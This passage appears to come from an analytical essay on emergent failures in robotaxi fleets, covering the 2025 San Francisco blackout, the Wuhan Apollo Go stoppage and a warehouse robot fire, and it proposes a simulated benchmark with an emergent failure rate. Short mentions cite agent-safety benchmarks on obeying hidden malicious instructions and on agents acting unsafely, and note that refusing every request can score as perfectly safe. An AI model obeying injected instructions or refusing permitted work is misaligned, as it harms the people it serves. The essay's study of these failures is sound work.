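Emergency dispatchers, who knew which cars mattered most, also had trouble getting through to Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline. A car that blocked a fire engine could therefore lead to a call that was delayed by the same backlog that had helped cause the blockage.

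But the hotline had failed before. In June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

### Was the blackout an emergent failure?

Under the strict test described earlier, the fleet has to fail although each car follows its own rules and would succeed alone. Plausible specifications for the blackout would be:

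- **F\*:** no car holds up traffic at a junction for more than two minutes.
- **F̂ᵢ:** car i treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, asks for confirmation if it is unsure, and waits for the reply.

A single Waymo in the blackout would probably have received an answer within seconds because no other cars would have needed the assistants, but hundreds of cars following the same rule waited much longer. If Waymo's account is right, the long waits were an emergent failure triggered by the blackout.

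Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. His view agrees with the analysis above about the cars, but it places the fault in one identifiable place, the company's operations.

The failure still counts as emergent if the engineer's specification only requires each remote assistant to answer one request after another, because every assistant did that. If the specification requires the team as a whole to answer every request within a minute, the team broke it and the failure was an ordinary one. Outsiders can't settle this, because Waymo declined to say at the hearing how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

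The answer also depends on F\*. If the rule were that a robotaxi must never wait in a traffic lane for advice, a single car could break it, and the failure would not be emergent. Smith comes close to this position when he argues that a car may belong at level 3 of the industry's scale of driving automation if it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. Level 3 systems rely on a person to take over when they reach their limits, whereas level 4 systems are supposed to reach a safe state by themselves.

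### Smaller jams

Two weeks before the blackout, three Waymos got into a deadlock very similar to the one at Altmann's door. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* describes a video, posted on 6 December, in which a Waymo facing uphill and another that has apparently pulled out of a driveway have touched and stopped, blocking a third. Waymo confirmed that two empty cars had made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. Its staff drove them away manually.

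This is a good candidate for an emergent failure, because each car could presumably have completed its turn if the other had not been there. But the published details don't rule out that one of them misjudged the distance, which would break any sensible local specification and make this an ordinary failure.

In March 2026, residents reported that Waymos repeatedly got stuck while turning right at a junction in Culver City, near Los Angeles. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* gives no confirmed cause. The cars seem to have failed one at a time at the same place, so this looks like a single-car fault that every copy of the software repeats. Such a fault can cause many jams across a fleet even if its cars do not interact.

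A cul-de-sac in Atlanta is harder to classify. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which draws on a report by CBS News from May 2026, describes Waymos that circled there without any apparent purpose. When residents put up a standee to slow the traffic, a dozen or more of the cars piled up. There may have been two different problems:

- Something kept sending cars into a street where they had no passenger to collect. If the routing software would do this to a lone car, it is a single-car fault. If it was trying to spread out idle cars and sent too many to the same place, the cause is collective.
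- The cars couldn't cope with the standee. One car might have turned round or backed out, but a dozen would have had little room to do so.

Sending one car into the same cul-de-sac, with the standee in place, would show whether the second problem could occur without the other cars. The report includes no explanation from Waymo for either problem.

### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, large crowds left a fireworks display near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that traffic and unexpected road closures trapped around a dozen Waymo robotaxis. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, puts the number in the dozens. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out, and crews had to tow them away. According to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars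 Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, clearing the cars took several hours, partly because the recovery crews had to drive into the same jam.

The jam began as an outside shock, since the crowds and closures would have caused heavy traffic even without robotaxis. The flat batteries were a limit of the individual cars, because a single electric robotaxi with too little charge for a wait of several hours would also have run out.

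There may still have been a collective effect. Each dead car blocked part of a road, which lengthened the wait for the others and drained more of their charge. If a car had enough charge to get through the original jam but not the longer one, the other cars caused its failure. To find out, an investigator would need each car's battery level and position over time, and none of the three reports contains them.

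Telling the fleet about dark signals reduces requests for confirmation in a blackout, but it would not have helped here because the cars were trapped. They needed more charge in reserve, or instructions to stay out of the area before the display ended.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

China's largest known robotaxi stoppage happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, in the Apollo Go fleet run by the technology company Baidu. Caixin Global (2026) reports that cars began stalling at 8:57 p.m., with some passengers stranded on an expressway and minor collisions. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic police officer who put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries.

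Fortune (2026) calls the San Francisco blackout probably the closest parallel, but the two events may have had different causes. According to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, the Wuhan cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as they were programmed to do in such cases. The authorities have not confirmed this, and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) states that neither the government nor Baidu had publicly explained the cause.

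If the column is right, Wuhan is a poor example of emergence. A lone car that lost its connection would also have stopped in the road, so each car would have violated a reasonable global specification by itself. The shared platform made many cars stop at once. More remote assistants might have shortened the waits in San Francisco, but they couldn't have helped cars that received no messages.

The explanation leaves open why the platform failed. The size of the fleet would still be part of the cause if too many cars had contacted the platform at the same moment, but not if a technician had installed a faulty update.

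The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed sources, that China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. The authorities also halted Baidu's service in Wuhan. Permits resumed in July, and by then residents had filmed Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets again, some with safety drivers. ifeng describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle a lost connection safely with its own systems. This is a local specification, so a tester could check it on one car by disconnecting it.

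### A collision in a warehouse

Warehouse failures leave fewer public records because they happen on private property. The best-known case is a fire in July 2021 at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots collect goods from the top of a large storage grid. Ocado attributed the fire to a collision between three robots.

A collision isn't emergent just because it involves more than one robot. If one robot had a faulty wheel or missed a command, it broke its local specification and the others were in its way. If all three correctly carried out commands that sent them to the same place, the collision was emergent, because each robot worked as specified but their combined behaviour failed. Investigators could distinguish these cases by checking the command logs and inspecting the robots.

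The robot collision in Erith set fire to a building, and the warehouse benchmarks described earlier would not capture that kind of damage. POGEMA blocks an attempted collision and subtracts a little from the score.

### Missing comparisons and uncounted delays

None of these events has a matched baseline. Nobody can repeat the evening of 20 December with human taxi drivers in place of the 829 Waymos. There were far fewer incidents the previous Saturday, but the traffic lights were working then. Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected by the blackout, but those cars had human drivers on board.

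The best comparison may be between the hours before and after about 5 p.m. that day, since the same fleet coped with dark signals until then. However, traffic, daylight and the number of people on the streets also changed over those hours. SFMTA accepts that the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars.

The cases are also few, and they are unrepresentative because videos of a jam spread quickly while an outage that a fleet handles well attracts little attention. Most information about causes comes from the companies, and even simple counts differ. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout, but the city's records show at least four such incidents and probably miss others.

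At the March hearing, Waymo cited an 88% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse compared with human drivers in San Francisco. Even if correct, that figure doesn't measure how often its cars block roads. Federal reporting doesn't measure this either, because the order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021 covers crashes and so doesn't apply when a robotaxi delays an ambulance without touching anything.

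The California Public Utilities Commission defines a *stoppage event* as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's figure of 1,593 is based on this definition. Waymo points out that the total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as those due to congestion, and says that only an expert review of each event could show whether the car really needed help.

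The measure has further weaknesses for studying emergence. If five cars block a junction one after another for 90 seconds each, the road is closed for seven and a half minutes, but the measure records no stoppage event. If ten cars block one another, it records ten events without showing that they are connected. It also leaves out the time that other drivers lose, which is the externality a benchmark should measure.

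With the time and location of each stoppage, researchers could reconstruct which cars blocked which. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator publicly how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the total three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality for other stoppage data, so San Francisco can't see where each car stopped or for how long.

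CBT News reports that after the blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars, said it was developing safety standards for remote operators. SFMTA wants the state to go further and require companies to give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages on request. It also wants companies to rehearse emergencies with the city, first in tabletop exercises and then, if the city asks, on the road.

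## Designing a benchmark that joins the formal model to an application

San Francisco's transport agency wants robotaxi companies to rehearse emergencies, and a simulator is the cheapest place to start. The benchmark task proposed below is one such rehearsal. It combines Altmann's definitions with lessons from existing benchmarks and from the blackout of December 2025. Nobody has built or run it, and its district and figures are invented.

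Altmann and colleagues add a step to the usual engineering cycle. Designers look for emergent effects once the agents run together, then revise the local specifications. A benchmark would give that step fixed scenarios and a score.

### A district without traffic lights

The district has 36 junctions with traffic lights, and a marked emergency route connects its fire station to its hospital. Its roads carry 2,000 cars, of which 200 are driverless (120 from maker A and 80 from maker B). Simulated human drivers control the rest. Each run lasts one hour. All the traffic lights fail after ten minutes, and an ambulance sets out at a random time after that.

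Ten remote operators answer requests from both makers' cars. Waymo has its own remote assistants, so this differs from the San Francisco case, but two small companies might well hire the same contractor. With shared operators, one maker's cars can also delay the other's even if they are never on the same road.

The global specification F\* is true of a run if:

- no vehicle hits a person or another vehicle;
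- whenever a stopped vehicle blocks the emergency route, the route is clear again within 60 seconds;
- the average delay is at most eight minutes per vehicle, compared with the same trips when the lights work.

A program can check all three conditions from the record of a one-hour run. "The ambulance eventually arrives" would be a poor condition, because a run that ends while the ambulance is still waiting doesn't show whether it would have arrived later.

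The local specifications F̂ᵢ are:

- **Maker A's cars** stop at a dark signal, take their turn and enter only if the path is clear. A car that is unsure asks an operator and waits where it is for the reply.
- **Maker B's cars** follow the same rule, but a car that gets no reply within 60 seconds turns into another street.
- **Each operator** takes the request that has waited longest and answers it within 30 seconds of opening it.

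Each of these describes what an agent does with the information it has, so a program can check it while other agents are present. The operators' specification doesn't limit how long a request waits before somebody opens it, so a long queue doesn't violate it.

The three rules could together obstruct an ambulance, even if every car and operator follows its rule. When the queue is long, A's cars stand at the busy junctions and B's cars leave for quieter streets. If one of those streets is the emergency route, B's cars could fill it just as the ambulance sets out.

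### Alone, together and replaced

In the first set of runs, one driverless car shares the district with 1,999 simulated human drivers and has all ten operators to itself. The organisers repeat this for both makers' cars from many starting points. If a car causes a violation of F\* in these runs, its maker should repair it before the test continues.

In the second set, all 200 driverless cars run together. This set would be needed even if the first had covered every possible situation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents that send each other messages, describes two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a pair.

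The third set is the matched baseline, in which simulated human drivers replace all 200 driverless cars while the trips, the outage, the ambulance's departure time and the random seeds stay the same. VehicleArena does this for one car, but here the whole fleet is under test. The organisers should also repeat part of the baseline with new seeds to see how much the delay varies by chance.

Two more replacements would help explain a failure. Giving the district unlimited operators removes the queue, and giving it 200 cars from one maker removes the mix of makers. If B's detours block the ambulance only because B's cars can't get a reply, the blockage should disappear with unlimited operators. It should also disappear if all the cars are A's, although A's cars might then block something else.

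### The emergent failure rate

The main score is the *emergent failure rate*, the share of runs that violate F\* among those in which every agent keeps its local specification:

emergent failure rate = (runs where every F̂ᵢ holds and F\* fails) / (runs where every F̂ᵢ holds)

Suppose the organisers run the full fleet 1,000 times and get these results:

| | F\* holds | F\* fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
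| Every F̂ᵢ holds | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| At least one F̂ᵢ fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The emergent failure rate is 45/900, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.6%. The other 40 failures don't count towards it, because in those runs some agent broke its own specification, for example by entering a junction out of turn. They matter just as much for the ambulance, so the benchmark results should also include the overall failure rate of 8.5%.

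Suppose that the human drivers in the baseline violate F\* in 18 of the same 900 runs, and that the driverless fleet also fails in nine of those 18. The fleet then fails in 5% of runs and the human drivers in 2%. All 45 of the fleet's failures fit the definition, but an engineer would look first at the 36 runs in which only the fleet failed.

The emergent failure rate becomes harder to use as fleets grow, because every car complies in fewer runs. If each of 200 cars independently breaks its local specification in one run out of 1,000, every car complies in about 82% of runs. If each does so in one run out of 100, that share drops to 13%. The runs that count are also likely to be the easier ones, since a confusing junction can make a car both break its rules and block the road. A fleet whose cars often misbehave in heavy traffic could therefore get a misleadingly low emergent failure rate.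 Publishing the number of runs that count would expose this. The organisers could also replay an excluded run with the faulty car's mistake corrected and see whether F\* still fails.

Makers could also influence the score by how they word F̂ᵢ. If maker A's specification required only that its cars avoid collisions, nearly every blocked road would count as emergent, and A could say its cars had worked as specified. The organisers should publish the local specifications next to the scores.

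### Measuring how badly a run fails

F\* gives the same verdict whether a car blocks the ambulance for 61 seconds or for half an hour. The benchmark should therefore also report:

- how many minutes the emergency route is blocked, and how much later the ambulance arrives than in the baseline;
- how much time other road users lose compared with the baseline, with early arrivals counted as zero;
- the longest wait for an operator and the largest number of cars waiting at once;
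- the share of each maker's passengers who reach their destination within the hour.

The last measure closes a loophole in F\*. If all 200 driverless cars stayed in their depots, their passengers would lose up to an hour each. This would add at most six minutes to the average delay across all 2,000 vehicles, so the run could still meet the eight-minute limit.

Many existing benchmarks have the same loophole. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks for language-model agents that use tools such as email or a web browser. In 24 of them, only safety counts towards the result, so an agent that refuses every request looks perfectly safe. Only two give more weight to more serious harm.

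### Finding where failure begins

A city cannot predict much about how 400 driverless cars will behave from a single score for 200. The benchmark should therefore vary the number of driverless cars, the mix of makers, the communication delay and the number of operators. The total number of cars stays at 2,000, so that a larger fleet replaces human drivers instead of adding traffic.

The backlog calculation for San Francisco leads to a general formula for the fleet size at which a queue starts to build up. Let c be the number of operators, h the minutes each request takes, r the number of dark junctions a car crosses per minute, and q the share of crossings at which it asks for help. The operators can answer c/h requests a minute, and N moving cars send N·r·q. The two are equal when

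N = c / (r·q·h)

Suppose each car crosses a dark junction every two minutes, and that A's cars request help at 35% of crossings and B's at 10%. With 60% of the fleet from A, the average request rate is 25% of crossings. If each request takes half a minute, N = 10 / (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5) = 160 cars.

| Setting | Fleet size at which the queue builds up |
|---|---|
| 60% A and 40% B, 10 operators, 30 seconds per request | 160 |
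| The same, with 10 seconds of communication delay per request | 120 |
| The same as the first row, with 15 operators | 240 |
| The same as the first row, but only A's cars | 114 |
| The same as the first row, but only B's cars | 400 |

With the first setting, the planned fleet of 200 is already too large. About 40 cars would be waiting at any time, for an average of two minutes each.

Whether 40 waiting cars violate F\* depends on where they stand, which the simulation can show but the formula can't. If F\* begins to fail at about 160 cars, the queue is probably the main cause. If it fails at 100, the formula leaves out something important, such as bursts of requests or two cars that block each other. If it still holds at 250, the streets have enough room for the waiting cars. The formula is much simpler than the proofs about swarms, but it gives a prediction that the simulation could disprove.

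Five fleet sizes, five mixes, four delays and four staffing levels make 400 settings, and testing them all thoroughly would take many runs. Running each setting 50 times, then concentrating further runs on those where the results change from mostly good to mostly bad, would take fewer. The fleet size found this way is an estimate, whereas Kouvaros and Lomuscio's emergence threshold comes with a proof that covers every larger swarm.

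### The same template elsewhere

The method needs several agents, a shared resource, a disturbance and a global specification that no single agent can guarantee. A factory cell and a team of hospital robots have all of these:

| | District | Factory cell | Hospital robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Cars from two makers, remote operators | Machines and vehicles from two suppliers | Delivery robots from two makers, staff who help them |
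| Disturbance | Traffic lights fail | A vehicle breaks down in a narrow passage | One of two lifts stops working |
| F\* | Emergency route clear within 60 seconds, no collisions, limited delay | Every part leaves within two hours, and no vehicle hits a person or a machine | No robot blocks a fire exit, and every delivery arrives within 30 minutes |
| Example of F̂ᵢ | Ask an operator if unsure, and wait | Keep a finished part until a vehicle collects it | Take the shortest free route, and ask for help if stuck |
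| Shared resource | Operators' time | Places to put parts | Space in the remaining lift |
| Matched baseline | Simulated human drivers | One central controller for the whole cell | Porters with trolleys |
| Graded measure | Minutes the route is blocked | Longest wait for a part | Minutes an exit is blocked |

The baseline with simulated drivers and porters shows whether the machines do worse than the people they replace. The baseline with a central controller shows how much performance the cell loses because its parts decide separately.

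### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the makers repair their cars and the next test shows no emergent failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Three thousand runs without a failure therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure probability is below one in a thousand. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires about 4,700 runs.

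A run counts towards n only if every agent keeps its local specification. The organisers need about 3,330 runs in total if 90% of them qualify, and more than 22,000 if only 13% do. On a computer that simulates an hour of traffic in six minutes, 3,330 runs take about 333 hours, or a little over three hours on 100 computers.

The word "independent" in this calculation is easy to misuse. Three thousand runs with different seeds but the same street map provide much evidence about that district and very little about one with narrower streets. The runs also share every mistake in the simulated human drivers. The result is therefore "below one in a thousand" only for blackouts of the kind this simulator produces, and only for the software versions that the organisers tested. If maker B changes its detour rule, the organisers must restart the count and include maker A's cars in the new runs, even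 though A has changed nothing.

### Calibration and fidelity

The simulator needs realistic inputs before its score can be applied to a real district. These include how long cars take to cross a dark junction, how often they ask for help, how long operators take to reply and how strongly drivers react when the car ahead brakes. Road tests can supply the last of these, as they did for adaptive cruise control, but much of the rest is in the companies' logs.

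The organisers should then test the simulator on an event they did not use to calibrate it. For example, they could calibrate it on several small outages and use it to predict how many cars stopped for more than two minutes in a large one. San Francisco's blackout would be a good test if Waymo released the time and place of each stop. Without that data, a city could measure delays at junctions where it has switched off the traffic lights for maintenance, although this would not show what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once.

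Li and colleagues found that nobody had validated the benchmarks in their review against incidents from real deployments. Thirty-four of the 40, including all nine that focus on several agents, use isolated test environments. None tests how one agent's failure spreads through a group.

They also argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools inside a sealed-off computer system, they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that offered an opportunity. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent's rate was 23.9%. But the two benchmarks use different tasks and agents, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

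A controlled comparison would run the same district at several levels of detail, as the four-level study did with the cloakroom robots. The organisers could start with the queue formula, move on to a traffic simulator, and then add simulated cameras and radio links. They could check individual encounters with a few real cars on a closed track. If the fleet fails more often at each step, the simpler levels underestimate failures too much to support a safety claim.

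### Rankings and hidden scenarios

A city might want to use the benchmark to choose between two fleets, but another benchmark might rank them differently. Li and colleagues compared 12 language models on four safety benchmarks and used Kendall's W to measure how far the rankings agreed. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20, for instance, had the worst score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the best on AgentDojo, which tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in their data.

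Some disagreement between the two tests is to be expected, because an agent can be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at spotting hidden instructions. Ten of the 12 models also scored zero on InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks, so it could hardly rank them. Within AgentDojo, rankings from four work settings, such as banking and travel, agreed closely.

For the district, this suggests reporting collisions, blocked routes and delays separately rather than as one number, and checking whether the fleets rank in the same order on several street maps. If the order holds, it probably reflects the fleets; otherwise it may reflect the maps.

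The organisers should keep some maps and outages secret and run the makers' software themselves. Otherwise a maker could program its cars to avoid a particular street, much as the StarCraft agents could win by memorising a list of moves. Each scored attempt reveals a little about the secret scenarios, so the organisers would have to limit attempts and replace the scenarios from time to time.

### When F\* is incomplete or disputed

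The fire service may want the emergency route clear within 30 seconds, while the makers consider two minutes reasonable. The organisers don't have to settle this before they run anything. If they save the position of every vehicle, they can apply each version of F\* to the same recorded runs. Suppose two fleets produce these emergent failure rates:

| Route must be clear within | Fleet X | Fleet Y |
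|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 6% |
| 120 seconds | 2% | 5% |

Fleet X causes more short blockages and fleet Y more long ones, so which fleet looks better depends on the limit. The organisers should publish all three rows and let the city choose the limit, because the city is responsible for the ambulances. If fleet X had been better in every row, the dispute about the limit would not have affected the ranking.

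Saved runs also help when F\* omits something important. Paramedics, bus drivers and residents could watch replays of runs that satisfied F\* and point out anything they would not accept, such as a car blocking a pedestrian crossing for ten minutes. The organisers could then add a condition to F\* and rescore the saved runs. If the reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen replays and object to none, the 3/n rule suggests that at most about 1% of the passing runs contain something they would notice and object to.

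### Can it find a failure nobody thought of?

A critic could argue that a benchmark only finds failures that somebody has already specified, whereas emergent failures are dangerous because they surprise people.

The objection holds for outcomes but is much weaker for causes. The requirement "The emergency route is clear within 60 seconds" doesn't refer to operators, queues or detours, so if the route is blocked because B's cars are avoiding A's, the run fails even if nobody had imagined that combination. Comparing the graded measures with the baseline can reveal other unexpected behaviour, because an engineer can investigate an unexplained jump in delay even when F\* still holds.

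Neither method can reveal something that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulated district without an emergency hotline would never show the delays that dispatchers faced in San Francisco, however many times it ran. The benchmark therefore needs new scenarios drawn from records of real incidents, and even a perfect score can't prove that a fleet is free of emergent failures.

### Using the results in a safety argument

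Engineers who want approval for a hazardous system often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. Benchmark results could be part of that evidence. ISO 21448, the car standard whose vocabulary Altmann uses, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. It requires evidence that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. The district task's fixed scenarios would measure how often a known problem occurs, and its varied settings may reveal an unknown one.

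Suppose the tests show that the fleet fails with more than 150 cars for ten operators. In ISO 21448 terms, the power cut is the triggering condition, and the missing limit on waiting time is an insufficiency of specification. The makers could hire more operators, limit the fleet or let cars cross on their own in more cases. They would then have to repeat the joint runs, because letting more cars cross on their own could cause collisions.

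ISO 21448 starts from one vehicle. For a group of machines, the closest guide is the one that Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted from an existing method for assuring machine-learning systems. They point out that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots deal with each robot individually and don't cover safety at the level of the swarm. AERoS has six stages, and each ends with a piece of the safety case:

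1. **Scope:** engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards.
2. **Safety requirements:** they turn the hazards into measurable limits. In the district, this is where the city would write F\*.
3. **Data:** they decide which conditions and faults the tests must cover, including the mix of scenarios.
4. **Behaviour:** they design the rules for the individual robots, which correspond to F̂ᵢ.
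5. **Verification:** they check the swarm against the limits. The emergent failure rate belongs here.
6. **Deployment:** they test the real system and log the differences they expect between the tests and everyday use.

The example requirements for a swarm of cloakroom robots closely resemble the problems of robotaxis. At most four robots may ask a trained person for help at the same time, and each trained person monitors between five and 20 robots. Other limits apply during failures. For example, if a tenth of the robots lose communication, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. The district could use a rule of the same form to test how well its fleet works with a broken radio link.

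As with the limit on parts in the factory cell, either something has to keep count of the requests for help, or each robot needs a stricter rule of its own.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the cloakroom requirements and checked nearly all of them in a 3D simulation, but they left a worked example of the whole AERoS process to future work. Their later cloakroom study tested some of the requirements. AERoS also doesn't specify who would sign a safety case for cars from two competing makers.

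### What the new driving rules ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the EU, the US, China, Japan and Britain backed them, and an official expects them to take effect in January 2027. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules cover systems at level 3 and above. A manufacturer must show in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

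Under the rules, a manufacturer could include results from the district in its safety case, provided it could show that its simulator was suitable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-road tests among the requirements, along with monitoring after the cars go on sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that authorities would judge whether a manufacturer's simulations are suitable and could ask for more tests.

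The duties in these accounts apply to one manufacturer and its own system, and the standard is a single driver. For a fleet, the nearest equivalent would be the matched baseline, in which 200 competent and careful people drive through the same blackout. Proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, so a manufacturer could argue for this comparison.

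The most relevant gap in the rules concerns the operators. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the working group behind the rules listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the original versions don't address. These subjects cover two of the four things that the district task varies, operator capacity and communication delay. The group has asked for three more years to work on its list.

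Cross-border approval makes a joint test harder to arrange. Under one of the two treaties that contain the rules, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. So maker A could get approval in one EU country and maker B in another, and their fleets might first meet in a city in a third. The body that licenses robotaxi services in that city is better placed to require a joint test, because both makers need a licence there.
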